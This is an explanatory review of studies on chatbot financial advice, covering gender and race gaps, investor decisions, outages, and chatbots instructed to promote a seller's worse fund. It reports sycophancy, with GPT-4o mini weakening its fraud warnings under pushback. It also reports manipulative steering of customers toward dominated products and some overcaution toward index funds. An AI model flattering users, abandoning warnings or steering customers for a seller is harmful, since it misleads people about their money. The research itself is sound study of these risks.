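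Ross and Lo's test can't assess this answer alone because it requires comparing the advice with what GPT-5.2 recommends to people of other ages, incomes and attitudes to risk. A sensible portfolio for one client is weak evidence of personal advice if a client with very different needs receives nearly the same one. However, University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* notes that chatbots can give inconsistent recommendations without being incorrect.

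Which test is most useful depends on the decision. Someone with no savings who asks how to start can benefit from an answer that omits a few details, because starting to save matters more than the exact percentage. Saturn's strict marking is more relevant to someone moving a pension, who needs every tax rule to be right. Even Claude Opus 5 failed 67% of the time on Saturn's hard questions.

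## How advice differs by gender, race and financial knowledge

Two people with the same income and savings can get different advice from a chatbot because they ask different questions, which economists call a demand effect. The chatbot may also answer the same question differently depending on who asks, which is a supply effect. People can reduce a demand effect by asking better questions, but a supply effect is harder to avoid because users don't see the answer that someone else would have received.

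### Whose questions lead to more wealth

Choukhmane and colleagues reran their life cycle simulation using prompts from one group of survey respondents at a time. In one run, for example, women had written every prompt, and in another, men had. Salaries, job losses and investment returns were the same in both runs, so any difference in wealth came from the prompts and GPT-5.2's answers to them. (The figures below are from the July 2026 version of the paper.)

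| Prompts compared | Wealth at age 60 | Average equity share | Total saved by age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's, compared with men's | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.94 points lower | almost the same |
| Lower financial literacy, compared with higher | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.64 points lower | higher |
| Never used AI for financial advice, compared with users | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | 0.43 points apart | 4.32% lower |

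(The percentages appear to come from the logarithm of wealth, which gives less weight to very large fortunes, so two different dollar gaps can both equal 4.1%.)

The researchers measured financial literacy with five standard questions and counted anyone who missed at least one as having lower literacy. GPT-5.2 told this group to save more but hold a smaller share in equities, and they ended up with less money because the smaller equity share outweighed the extra saving. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports that the lower-literacy group's prompts contained less information about their finances, which made the advice less personal. People new to AI also ended up with less money, but because GPT-5.2 recommended that they save less.

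The three gaps can't be added together, because one person can belong to several of these groups. They also don't show that learning more about finance would earn someone $46,000, since people with different levels of financial knowledge may differ in other ways that affect what they write.

### The same prompt with two labels

The lifetime gap between men and women could reflect GPT-5.2's response to what women asked or to signs that a woman was asking. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. Some prompts from both men and women therefore stated the wrong gender.

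They then fitted this regression to the advice for people of working age:

change in equity share = D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + S × (the label says "woman") + group effect + error

Here the equity share includes only diversified funds. The group effect is a separate constant for each combination of age range, income range and employment status. D is the demand effect because it compares women's prompts with men's under the same label. S is the supply effect because it compares the two labels, which were randomly assigned to prompts, for authors of the same gender.

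This table shows the estimates in percentage points, compared with a man's prompt labelled as a man's.

| | Label "I am a man" | Label "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man wrote the prompt | 0 | −0.54 |
| A woman wrote the prompt | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the 1.50-point gap came from the prompts and one-third from the label. Given the margins of error, the label's share could be anywhere from roughly 22% to 50%.

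Men mentioned stocks and investment strategies more often in their prompts, while women more often mentioned debt and safe products such as certificates of deposit. GPT-5.2 recommended 0.19 points less in riskier holdings, such as individual shares and cryptocurrency, in response to women's prompts. This gap also came entirely from differences in the prompts, and the gender label had no effect.

The two-thirds figure applies to a single year's investment advice. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* applies it to the lifetime gap in wealth, but the paper warns against this. The labels were more explicit than the hints of gender in ordinary prompts, and the experiment excluded prompts from people who had, for example, called themselves a mother or a wife. Those prompts might produce a different split.

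The researchers repeated the experiment with race. Compared with White respondents' prompts, Black respondents' prompts led to an equity share 0.66 points higher, and Asian respondents' prompts led to a share 0.65 points lower. The labels "I am Black" and "I am Asian" had no significant effect, and the margins of error exclude an effect as large as that of "I am a woman". GPT-5.2 could still respond to less obvious signals of race, such as names or dialect.

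### What a small gap costs over 30 years

Other models besides GPT-5.2 also show the gender gap. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, gave 33 widely used models from five companies prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". The share of money the models advised putting into equity funds was 1.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. The gap appeared across companies, in older and newer models, and in simpler and more complex ones. It shrank but did not disappear when the prompt contained more information about the investor.

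Suppose that shares return 7% a year and bonds 3%, and that four people each invest $100,000 and rebalance every year. If s is the equity share, each person has this much after 30 years:

100,000 × (1.03 + 0.04 × s)^30

| Equity share | Gap it represents | Annual return | After 30 years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | none | 5.60% | $512,800 | none |
| 64.5% | the label's effect on GPT-5.2 | 5.58% | $509,900 | $2,900 |
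| 63.2% | the average of 33 models | 5.53% | $502,400 | $10,400 |
| 62% | the lifetime gap between women's and men's prompts | 5.48% | $495,600 | $17,200 |

The last investor ends up with 3.4% less than the first. If they each saved $10,000 a year instead, the difference would be 2.1%, because most of the money would have less time to grow.

In return for the shortfall, the more cautious investor gets a little safety. If share prices fell by 40%, the person with 65% in shares would lose 26.0% of their savings, and the person with 62% would lose 24.8%. The more cautious investor would also end up with more money if shares did worse than bonds over the whole period.

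### Chatbots that disagree about the same client

A study in the *Journal of Financial Planning* compared seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. According to the University of Georgia, the researchers asked each one about three invented people and changed only the person's race and gender. The first was a 30-year-old with a family and an income of $100,000 who needed an emergency fund. The second, in the same position, needed a portfolio for $300,000 and wanted to take little risk. The third was a 67-year-old retiree who wanted to know how much to withdraw each year.

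ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone, about $10,000 more than the other chatbots' average. Meta AI recommended fewer shares to women, and DeepSeek told African Americans to hold no cash in their portfolios. All seven chatbots recommended to every user that they withdraw 4% a year in retirement.

The bias in emergency-fund advice may vary from place to place. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) includes a pair of answers in which a model told a man to save six months of essential expenses and a woman to save at least three. In another pair, a model told the man to save at least 10% of his monthly income and the woman to save regularly, "even if it is just Rs. 100" (a little over a dollar). These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such differences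 occur.

A much larger experiment found less evidence of bias. For *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), researchers at Bond University in Australia gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 descriptions of 1,000 invented clients. Each model chose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares for each client, and repeated the task five times. In this conjoint experiment, the researchers varied nine details at once, including risk tolerance, investment timeline, income, gender and ethnicity, and used a regression to estimate the effect of each.

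Risk tolerance and timeline had the largest effect on all three models' advice. GPT 5.5 showed no detectable effect of gender or ethnicity. Claude's odds of choosing a riskier portfolio were 44% higher for women than for otherwise similar men, contrary to the usual pattern. Gemini's odds of choosing a riskier portfolio were 31% to 37% lower for Black, Hispanic and Asian clients than for White ones.

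The results for Claude and Gemini are less certain than they look. The regressions for each model appear to treat the five answers about each client as independent evidence, but the five were identical in 83% to 92% of cases. If the repeats added no information, Claude's gender effect would fall within the margin of error. Gemini's ethnicity effect was not significant in a separate run with one answer per client.

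Differences between the models were much clearer, and a client's choice of chatbot can affect the advice more than the client's gender does. Claude chose a riskier portfolio than GPT 5.5 for 253 of the 1,000 clients and a safer one for only three. On average, Claude's portfolios had about 58% in shares and Gemini's about 52%, a gap roughly three times the gender gap that Foltyn and Olsson found. The models also responded to some goals in opposite ways. Claude chose more shares when the goal was a child's education than when it was retirement, while the other two chose fewer.

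### Why the results differ

| | How the prompt gave gender | What the model decided | Result for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choukhmane and colleagues | A label on a real person's prompt | Open advice, converted into amounts | 0.54 points less in diversified shares |
| Foltyn and Olsson | One changed word | Share of money in equity funds | 1.8 points less |
| University of Georgia | Stated with race | Emergency fund, portfolio, withdrawals | Safer advice from some chatbots |
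| *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* | One of nine details | One of three portfolios | No detectable effect, or more risk (Claude) |

One likely reason is that the conjoint experiment always stated the client's risk tolerance, timeline and goal, which left little for a model to infer from gender. The gap Foltyn and Olsson found also narrowed when they gave the models more information. Ordinary users often leave these facts out, so the conjoint experiment may understate the bias they encounter.

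The conjoint experiment also gave the models only three portfolios to choose from, spaced 30 points apart. A model could reproduce a gap of 1.8 points only by moving about six women in 100 down one portfolio. A model that can recommend any percentage could produce the same gap by lowering its recommendation slightly for every woman.

Sample size matters because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same prompt five times, the recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. With that much variation, a researcher repeating one prompt would need about 200 answers for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.8 points, and about 2,300 for a gap of 0.54 points. A difference between two single answers is therefore weak evidence of bias, which is a reason for caution about the seven-chatbot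 comparison if it relied on few repeats.

Advice can also differ when gender is only implied. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) sent 2,400 requests for financial advice to GPT-4, using stereotypically male or female professions instead of stating gender. CTech's *The researcher who proved ChatGPT is sexist* reports that users in the female professions received more conservative investment suggestions, in simpler and more condescending language. But a profession also suggests income, job security and education, so the model may not have been responding to gender alone.

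### Human advisers and their own portfolios

Clients of human advisers can get different advice depending on how the adviser invests. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, asked the 190 advisers in the King's Business School study about their own investments. The advisers worked at private banks in Western Europe and answered in 2019 and 2020. They held an average of 41% of their own money in shares, and their clients held 28%. Advisers who held 31 percentage points more of their money in shares had clients who held about 5 points more. This relationship was weaker for older and more experienced advisers.

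Every adviser judged the same ten fictional clients from the previous section, so those results can't reflect cautious clients choosing cautious advisers, as results for real clients may. Advisers' own investments affected their recommendations of the riskiest portfolios but not of safer ones, so projection was a smaller problem here than among their real clients.

The researchers then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite advise the same clients with and without a description of the adviser whose role the model was to play. With the description, Gemini's recommendations followed the adviser's own investments, despite an instruction to ignore personal background, while GPT-4o's hardly did. The effect disappeared without the description, so a bank that builds an assistant for its advisers could avoid the problem by not giving the model the adviser's profile.

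Human advisers also treat men and women differently. *Gender differences in financial advice* used the minutes of about 27,000 meetings between advisers and clients. Advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women than to men at the same level of risk, and gave women rebates on upfront charges less often. The paper attributes this to advisers stereotyping their clients, citing as evidence that women who knew more about finance rejected recommendations more often, while men who knew more did not.

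The chatbot studies mainly measured how much the chatbots advised people to save or hold in shares, so they don't show whether chatbots also recommend more expensive funds to women. No client benefits from paying a higher fee for the same risk, whereas holding somewhat less in shares can suit a cautious client.

### When different advice is justified

An adviser who knows little about a client has to guess, and ignoring a relevant fact makes the guess worse. Women live longer on average, so their savings have to last longer. Women also tend to be less willing to take financial risks, and a cautious plan is better for a client than a riskier one they would abandon in a crash. Giving everyone the same advice is also a guess, because it treats each client as an average of men and women. Choukhmane told Vereckey that some variation in advice is desirable because life expectancy and income risk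 differ between men and women.

The case against using gender is that an adviser can usually infer very little about an individual from it. Suppose the best equity share averages 62% for men and 60% for women, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. An adviser who recommends 61% to everyone will typically miss a client's best share by 15.03 points, compared with 15.00 points for one who uses gender. Asking about the client's risk tolerance and plans could reduce the error far more.

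Using gender also makes the advice to every woman more cautious. A woman who is happy to take risks gets a portfolio based on other women's caution, and she has no way of knowing it. If many women follow such advice, they will have less wealth on average. Some of the text that models learn from may reflect past stereotypes about women and money rather than what women want or need.

Women's longer life expectancy is a poor defence of the gap that Choukhmane and colleagues found. A longer retirement is a reason to save more, but the label "I am a woman" did not significantly change how much GPT-5.2 recommended saving, and the estimate was slightly lower for women. The label did lower the recommended equity share, and a longer life is not an obvious reason to hold fewer shares. An assumption that women tolerate less risk explains the result better. That assumption might be right on average,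 but a chatbot can ask users about their risk tolerance instead.

Advice that differs by race is harder to judge. Swarn Chatterjee, who co-wrote the seven-chatbot study, suggested to the University of Georgia that a model might recommend a larger emergency fund to a man from a minority group because he could take longer to find a new job. If employers do discriminate, the extra savings could support him through a longer search. But cash usually earns less than shares, so he would probably earn less on his savings because of other people's discrimination, and he may not need the larger fund if his job is secure. A chatbot could explain the risk and let him decide how much to set aside, instead of raising the amount without giving a reason.

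Differences in advice are easier to justify when they come from what people ask. If a woman writes that she is worried about debt and grocery bills, advice to keep more cash may be what she needs. This justification is weaker for people with less financial knowledge, who may get worse advice because they don't know which facts to mention.

Researchers can test whether a difference in advice is justified by giving the model the fact that is supposed to explain it. If a model recommends fewer shares to women because it assumes they dislike risk, the gap should vanish when men and women state the same risk tolerance. If a gap remains, that assumption can't be the whole explanation. Foltyn and Olsson's results suggest that missing information explains only part of the gap in current models.

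## How people decide with a chatbot's help

Good advice helps only people who ask for it, describe their situation, understand the answer and act on it. In experiments, chatbots have helped people with each of these steps, but most participants faced imagined problems or small stakes. Studies of real markets show that chatbots influence trading, but they do not show whether their users end up better off.

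### What people admit to a chatbot

Embarrassment can stop people from asking for help or from describing the whole problem. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments in which Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang tested whether AI makes it easier to do both. In one, 965 people imagined a problem such as a large credit card debt, caused by either unavoidable medical bills or frivolous spending. Most preferred to explain it to a human adviser, except when the cause was embarrassing. In another, with 744 people, describing the AI as highly skilled also made people more likely to choose it.

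In the last experiment, people described an embarrassing problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser, and were paid more if they disclosed more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time with a human and 15% of the time with an AI. This suggests that people felt less judged by the AI, but it doesn't show that they revealed more facts to it.

People who are willing to be frank may still not know what to mention. Choukhmane and colleagues found that only about a third of the people they surveyed included a dollar amount when describing their finances. Huang and Ouyang argue in *Soft Information, Hard Decisions* that this kind of missing information helps explain why automated advisers manage less than 2% of the world's professionally managed money. An adviser that doesn't know what a client wants will make recommendations that the client has to correct, and the clients who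 can correct them well are probably the ones who need advice least.

### Who gains from a summary

A chatbot can also summarize a long document so that an ordinary investor can follow it. Kim, Muhn, Nikolaev and colleagues tested this in *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality* (2024), using transcripts of the calls in which companies discuss their results with analysts. As LeCompte describes the experiment in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, participants read the original transcripts, GPT-4o summaries for experts, or GPT-4o summaries for people with little financial knowledge. They then predicted whether each company's earnings would rise and divided an imaginary $1,000 between two companies' shares and cash.

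Muhn (2025), in *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions*, registered a plan for 1,800 participants and a formula for scoring their predictions. A participant's answer, r, runs from −5 (earnings will fall) to 5 (earnings will rise), and the error is

| outcome − (r / 10 + 0.5) |,

where the outcome is 1 if earnings rose and 0 if they didn't. An answer of 3 therefore counts as an 80% chance of a rise. Its error is 0.2 if earnings rise and 0.8 if they don't.

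Compared with the transcripts, summaries matched to the reader's knowledge made predictions 18% more accurate for sophisticated participants and 7% more accurate for unsophisticated ones. If the sophisticated participants were already more accurate, the summaries widened the gap. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching and how much from having any summary.

MIT News quotes a TechCrunch report that investors who used the summaries "realize higher returns", but the money was imaginary and the returns excluded trading costs. The transcripts also date from 2010 to 2022, so look-ahead bias may have helped GPT-4o even though the companies' names were hidden.

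Records of real use also suggest that the benefit depends on the user. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.7 million stock queries and found that differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers they received. HEC Paris reports that people may get better at using chatbots with practice.

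### Correcting a mistaken belief

Some investors understand advice but don't believe it, because they already hold a mistaken view, such as that past performance reliably predicts future returns. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, tested whether GPT-4o could change such views. Participants rated ten common misconceptions from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), without knowing the statements were false, and explained why they found their highest-rated one convincing. GPT-4o then argued against it, using reasoning the researchers had collected from finance professors.

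In the first study (final sample of 239 people), belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that participants also discussed. The change was still present ten days later among those who returned. People mostly became unsure of the misconception rather than convinced of the opposite.

The second study compared this chatbot with three alternatives, using 721 people.

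| What participants did | Change in belief, compared with an unrelated task | Became more convinced of the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot told to correct them | 49 points less belief | about 8% |
| Used a chatbot told only to discuss the belief | not significant | 27.6% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | not significant | about 20% |
| Did an unrelated task | none | 10.8% |

Discussing a belief with a chatbot that doesn't try to correct it can therefore strengthen the belief. But the two chatbots differed in format as well as instructions, because only the corrective one held a conversation of several messages. The researchers also dropped 24% of the corrective chatbot's users from the analysis, partly for sending too few relevant messages, but only 1% of the other's. If the dropped users' beliefs had changed no more than those of people doing the unrelated task, the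 corrective chatbot's effect would still be large, at about 37 points instead of 49.

The third study tested whether the chatbot's arguments worked better when they matched the reader's knowledge. Matched arguments reduced belief by 54 points, but arguments at least three levels too simple reduced it by 26. Arguments that were too advanced worked about as well as matched ones.

This is weaker evidence for matching than it seems. Only people who rated their knowledge fairly highly could receive arguments three levels below it, and in the first study, knowledgeable people changed their minds less anyway. The final sample also included only 44% of the matched group, compared with 80% of the group with simple arguments. If the excluded people had not changed their minds at all, the average reductions would have been almost the same, at about 24 and 21 points.

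### Better reasoning, but only while the chatbot is there

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a UK research company, on whether a chatbot reduces common errors in reasoning. In August 2025, BIT asked 3,793 UK and US adults to make a series of imagined decisions. Some participants had no chatbot, and some could click to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash. Others saw its advice before answering, and others used a version that encouraged them to reflect without giving them the answer.

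In one decision, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Money they had already spent shouldn't affect the choice, because they couldn't get it back. Without the chatbot, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when they had paid $300 than when they had paid $30. Seeing Gemini's advice reduced the gap to 16 points, while optional access and the reflective version made no significant difference. The test is flawed because people who had paid $30 would owe another $270 if they kept the hotel, which is a good reason to switch.

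A cleaner test measured outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Participants imagined driving a passenger to the airport by a route that made drivers late 11% of the time, instead of one that did so 15% of the time. If the passenger missed the flight, the share who would choose the worse route next time rose by 32 percentage points without Gemini's advice and by 10 points with it. Investors make a similar mistake when they abandon a sensible fund after one bad year.

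The chatbot also made people more susceptible to a decoy. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online bundle for $125. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125, which offers less than the bundle for the same price and can make the bundle look like a bargain. The decoy didn't increase demand for the bundle among people without a chatbot, but it did among people who saw Gemini's advice. In BIT's own trials, Gemini could explain that the decoy pushes people towards the bundle and then recommend the bundle anyway.

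The benefits did not carry over to new decisions. When BIT took the chatbot away and posed similar problems about a cinema ticket and gym classes, the groups' answers did not differ significantly. Dropout makes the results less certain. Among people who started, 94% of those without a chatbot finished, compared with only 70% of those who had to see its advice, and those who stayed may have been more patient or careful.

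A chatbot can also make people more confident when it is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested people on questions, not specifically about finance, chosen because the AI answered them incorrectly. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, yet were nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalising errors reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Real investors also have money at stake, but they may not learn for years that an answer was wrong.

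### From advice to action

The best test of whether chatbots lead people to invest is a 374-participant experiment in *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026). LeCompte describes the design in *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*. Participants first chose between cash, an ordinary share fund and a similar fund that selects companies on environmental and social grounds, knowing only the options' names. They then reconsidered using a search engine, a chatbot (Gemini 2.0 Flash, not identified to them by name) or neither. Those who picked a fund were paid according to its gain or loss.

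People with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market, and to stay in it, than people in either other group. They also found investing less difficult and felt more confident in their choices. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 125 people. A simple comparison of groups that size would reliably detect an effect only if it changed the behavior of roughly one person in six or more. A significant result from such a small sample can overstate the true effect.

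Entering the stock market is usually good for someone with long-term savings and no shares, according to the life cycle theory that Choukhmane and colleagues used. It is a bad idea for someone who needs the money next month, and an experiment that only counts how many people invest can't separate these two cases.

People may also follow advice less when they know it comes from AI. Money Management, an Australian trade publication, describes an experiment in which investors read the same forecast attributed to different sources. They found it less credible when it came from AI, and responded less when human analysts had used AI to produce it. Women responded more to AI forecasts than men did.

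People might accept AI advice more readily if a human makes the final recommendation. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) tested this with customers of a large European savings bank, who received advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. It reports that fears of bankers inefficiently overriding the AI were unfounded.

A chatbot that people readily follow helps them only if its advice is good. When Greubel and colleagues had a chatbot promote one of two funds, the share of people choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points if the chatbot promoted it, and fell by even more if the chatbot promoted the worse one.

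### Whether chatbots flatter investors

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach the chatbots to agree with users. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, cites research in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An investor excited about a fraudulent investment would be especially vulnerable to this tendency to agree.

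Powdthavee tested seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, in 3,360 conversations about 12 investments. Some were ordinary, some were risky and some were fraudulent, such as schemes with impossible returns. The user either asked neutrally for an honest assessment or was already enthusiastic. Enthusiasm did not weaken the warnings about the frauds, which averaged 4.57 for neutral users and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones on a scale from 0 to 5.

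The user then pushed back, for example by claiming to have done research or to have already committed. Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger. The strength of GPT-4o mini's warnings fell from 4.37 to 2.04, well below the minimum acceptable level of 3 that Powdthavee had set. In one conversation, it dropped its warning entirely and provided a checklist for going ahead. Across all the models, however, they switched to endorsing the investment in only 9 of 3,350 replies.

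Powdthavee also asked 1,201 members of the public to act as the adviser. This table shows how often people and models endorsed each kind of investment before any pushback.

| Investment | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as an S&P 500 index fund | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Medium risk, such as a high-yield bond fund | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Fraudulent | 0% | 13–14% |

The models' perfect record on fraud is partly due to their general caution, since they endorsed even the low-risk funds less than half the time. This caution would protect someone from fraud, but it might also discourage a nervous saver from buying a cheap index fund.

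When the user pushed back, between 16% and 26% of people stopped warning about the frauds, depending on the scheme and how the conversation began, compared with at most 8% of the models' replies. But the figures for people are self-reported. When a program was used to judge what people wrote, the rates were lower, at 4% to 12%, in conversations where the user had started out enthusiastic. The study didn't include professional advisers, so it doesn't show that chatbots are better than them.

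A model can resist pressure about an obvious fraud and still reinforce a subtler mistake. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the chatbot that only discussed misconceptions left more people convinced of them. Eric So, one of the researchers, gives flattery as one reason in Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*. But the researchers also asked GPT-4o how much it agreed with each misconception, with no user to flatter. On average, it agreed with several of them, and its answers to the same question varied. GPT-4o may therefore have confirmed some users' mistakes because it was wrong, not because it was flattering them.

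The way people phrase a question can also lead a chatbot to agree with them. Damm and colleagues gave participants particular beliefs about the investments and found that those with a chatbot could use it to confirm and strengthen those beliefs, even though the chatbot was not biased. Someone who asks why a fund is a good investment may get an accurate list of its advantages and nothing about its fees. Asking for the strongest case against the investment is a simple precaution. The misconception study offers some support for this, since GPT-4o changed people's minds when instructed to argue the other side.

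### What happens when ChatGPT stops working

ChatGPT outages provide a natural experiment on real investors, because their causes usually have nothing to do with the stock market. If trading falls during an outage, some investors were probably using ChatGPT to trade. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading does fall. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), the fall was larger for companies that had just released news and for those owned by institutions that trade frequently. Much of the effect may therefore come from professionals rather than households.

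After ChatGPT's release, the trades of retail investors, who trade for themselves, moved closer to ChatGPT's reading of company news, and this alignment faded during outages, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025). Xiumin Martin, one of the researchers, concludes that ChatGPT is narrowing the information gap between institutions and some retail investors. But the trading tests described earlier show that trading on ChatGPT's reading of the news does not necessarily make money.

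AI-assisted trading could both help and harm the wider market. Cheng and colleagues found that it made share prices reflect more information in the long run. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, analyzed 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that chatbots lead retail investors to trade alike, which creates a new risk that diversification can't remove. Both could be true, because investors who react to the same news can make prices more accurate on ordinary days and still all sell together in a crisis.

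Studies of ChatGPT outages probably understate how much investors depend on chatbots, because someone who can't reach ChatGPT can try Claude or Gemini. A newer study, LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, covers outages at all three, which according to LeCompte account for nearly 80% of use. Outages are also too short to show how chatbots affect slower decisions, such as how much to save for retirement.

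Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted longer, but the evidence from it is about professionals. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

### What nobody has measured in household accounts

None of these studies gave chatbots to randomly chosen households and tracked whether they saved more, paid lower fees or held on to their investments in a crash. This gap matters more as chatbots gain access to people's accounts, because customers who can act on a recommendation within the same conversation have less time to reconsider it. At least ten retail brokers and trading platforms connected AI agents to live accounts in the first half of 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *Retail Investors Put $27 Million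 Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain*. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital began letting customers set up savings plans and place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (Fortune, 2026).

The portfolio in Finance Magnates' headline gained 19.04% between March and early August, compared with 12.24% for the S&P 500. Success stories like this are a poor substitute for a trial. This one covers a single portfolio over five months, run with human oversight, and people who started copying it later may not have earned the same return.

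Two registered trials would provide better evidence. *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* tests whether AI can reduce retail investors' tendency to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long. In *Robo-Advising Meets Large Language Models*, Lu (2025) plans to add a chatbot to an automated investment service and measure clients' financial knowledge and returns over time.

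Returns alone would be a poor measure of success because they vary so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of δ, when returns have a standard deviation of σ across investors, a trial needs about

2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

people in each group. If σ is 20 percentage points and δ is 1 point a year, that is about 6,300 people per group. Fees, emergency savings, expensive debt and regular contributions vary less with the market, so a trial could measure a chatbot's effect on them sooner.

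## How chatbots steer customers towards a seller's product

A company can instruct its customer chatbot to promote certain products. In experiments from 2026, chatbots with such instructions led many people to choose the promoted product, even when it was the worse option and even when a notice warned of the seller's interest. Training can also lead models to favour certain products without any instruction. The two kinds of favouritism can look the same to a customer, but they need different remedies.

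### Two funds and one right answer

Greubel and colleagues measured this steering with their choice between two index funds, one of which is a dominated option (worse whatever the market does). Fund A has the lower fixed fee, b, on each contribution, and fund B has the lower percentage fee, a, on the final value. With a regular contribution of x and market growth of G, the investor ends up with

(x − b) × (1 − a) × G.

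A is therefore better if

x < [bB(1 − aB) − bA(1 − aA)] / (aA − aB).

Suppose fund A charges $1 and 2%, and fund B charges $3 and 1%. The threshold is (2.97 − 0.98) / 0.01 = $199. Fund A is better for someone contributing $100, and fund B is better for someone contributing $300.

The experiment used larger fees (2 units and 9% for A, 6 units and 3% for B), which put the threshold at 66.7 units. Participants received 100 units in each of six rounds and decided how much to invest every round. They saw the exact fees and chose a fund only after making this decision. Their contribution already determined which fund was better, so advice could affect only whether they found it.

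In April and May 2026, 2,300 people took part as investors. Some received no advice, and the rest exchanged messages with a chatbot or a person. The researchers randomly assigned the fund each adviser promoted. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and received the fees, the investor's contribution and an instruction to promote one fund, but no scripted arguments. When the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time.

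One version of the chatbot appeared as a neutral AI adviser, and another as an adviser from the investor's own bank. The bank version came with a notice that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on the investor's choice. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, and their investors saw a similar notice. This table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

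| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Member of the public | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

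Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference. Given the margin of error, the bank's label and notice together could have prevented at most about 9 points of the harm. But the notice did not name the fund that would earn the bank its bonus. A notice that the bank earns more from fund A might work better.

Both chatbots influenced investors more than members of the public did. The comparison with professionals is much less certain because only 200 investors had a professional adviser. When the adviser promoted the worse fund, the difference between professionals and chatbots was not significant.

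Chatbots and people exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors, and both based their arguments mostly on fees. When GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, the chatbots averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, a difference that accounted for much of the gap in their success. A model might rate its own advice too highly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Investors also had trouble noticing bad advice. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 3.75 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

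### Who the chatbot helped and misled

The chatbots' effect depended on how much people invested. Among those who invested less than the threshold, only 28% chose the better fund without advice, but 74% to 86% did when a chatbot promoted it. Among those who invested more, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

The University of Bayreuth's press release *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) presents this as evidence that biased AI can mislead financially capable people. People who invested more did score higher on financial literacy. But the 28% result is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many people picked the fund with the lower percentage fee. That was fund B, which was the right choice only for large contributions. Some of the people who looked capable may have chosen correctly only because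 they followed the same rule.

### What a virtual fund leaves untested

The fees and odds in the experiment imply that choosing the wrong fund cost participants less than 9 pence on average, so they had little reason to check the chatbot's arithmetic. They might be more careful with their life savings, but real fees are often harder to find, and a small annual difference can cost thousands over a career.

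The experiment also used invented companies and a single decision. A real customer might know the bank's reputation, compare its funds with a competitor's or ask a friend. Over time, customers might learn to distrust a chatbot that kept recommending expensive products, or come to rely on it more.

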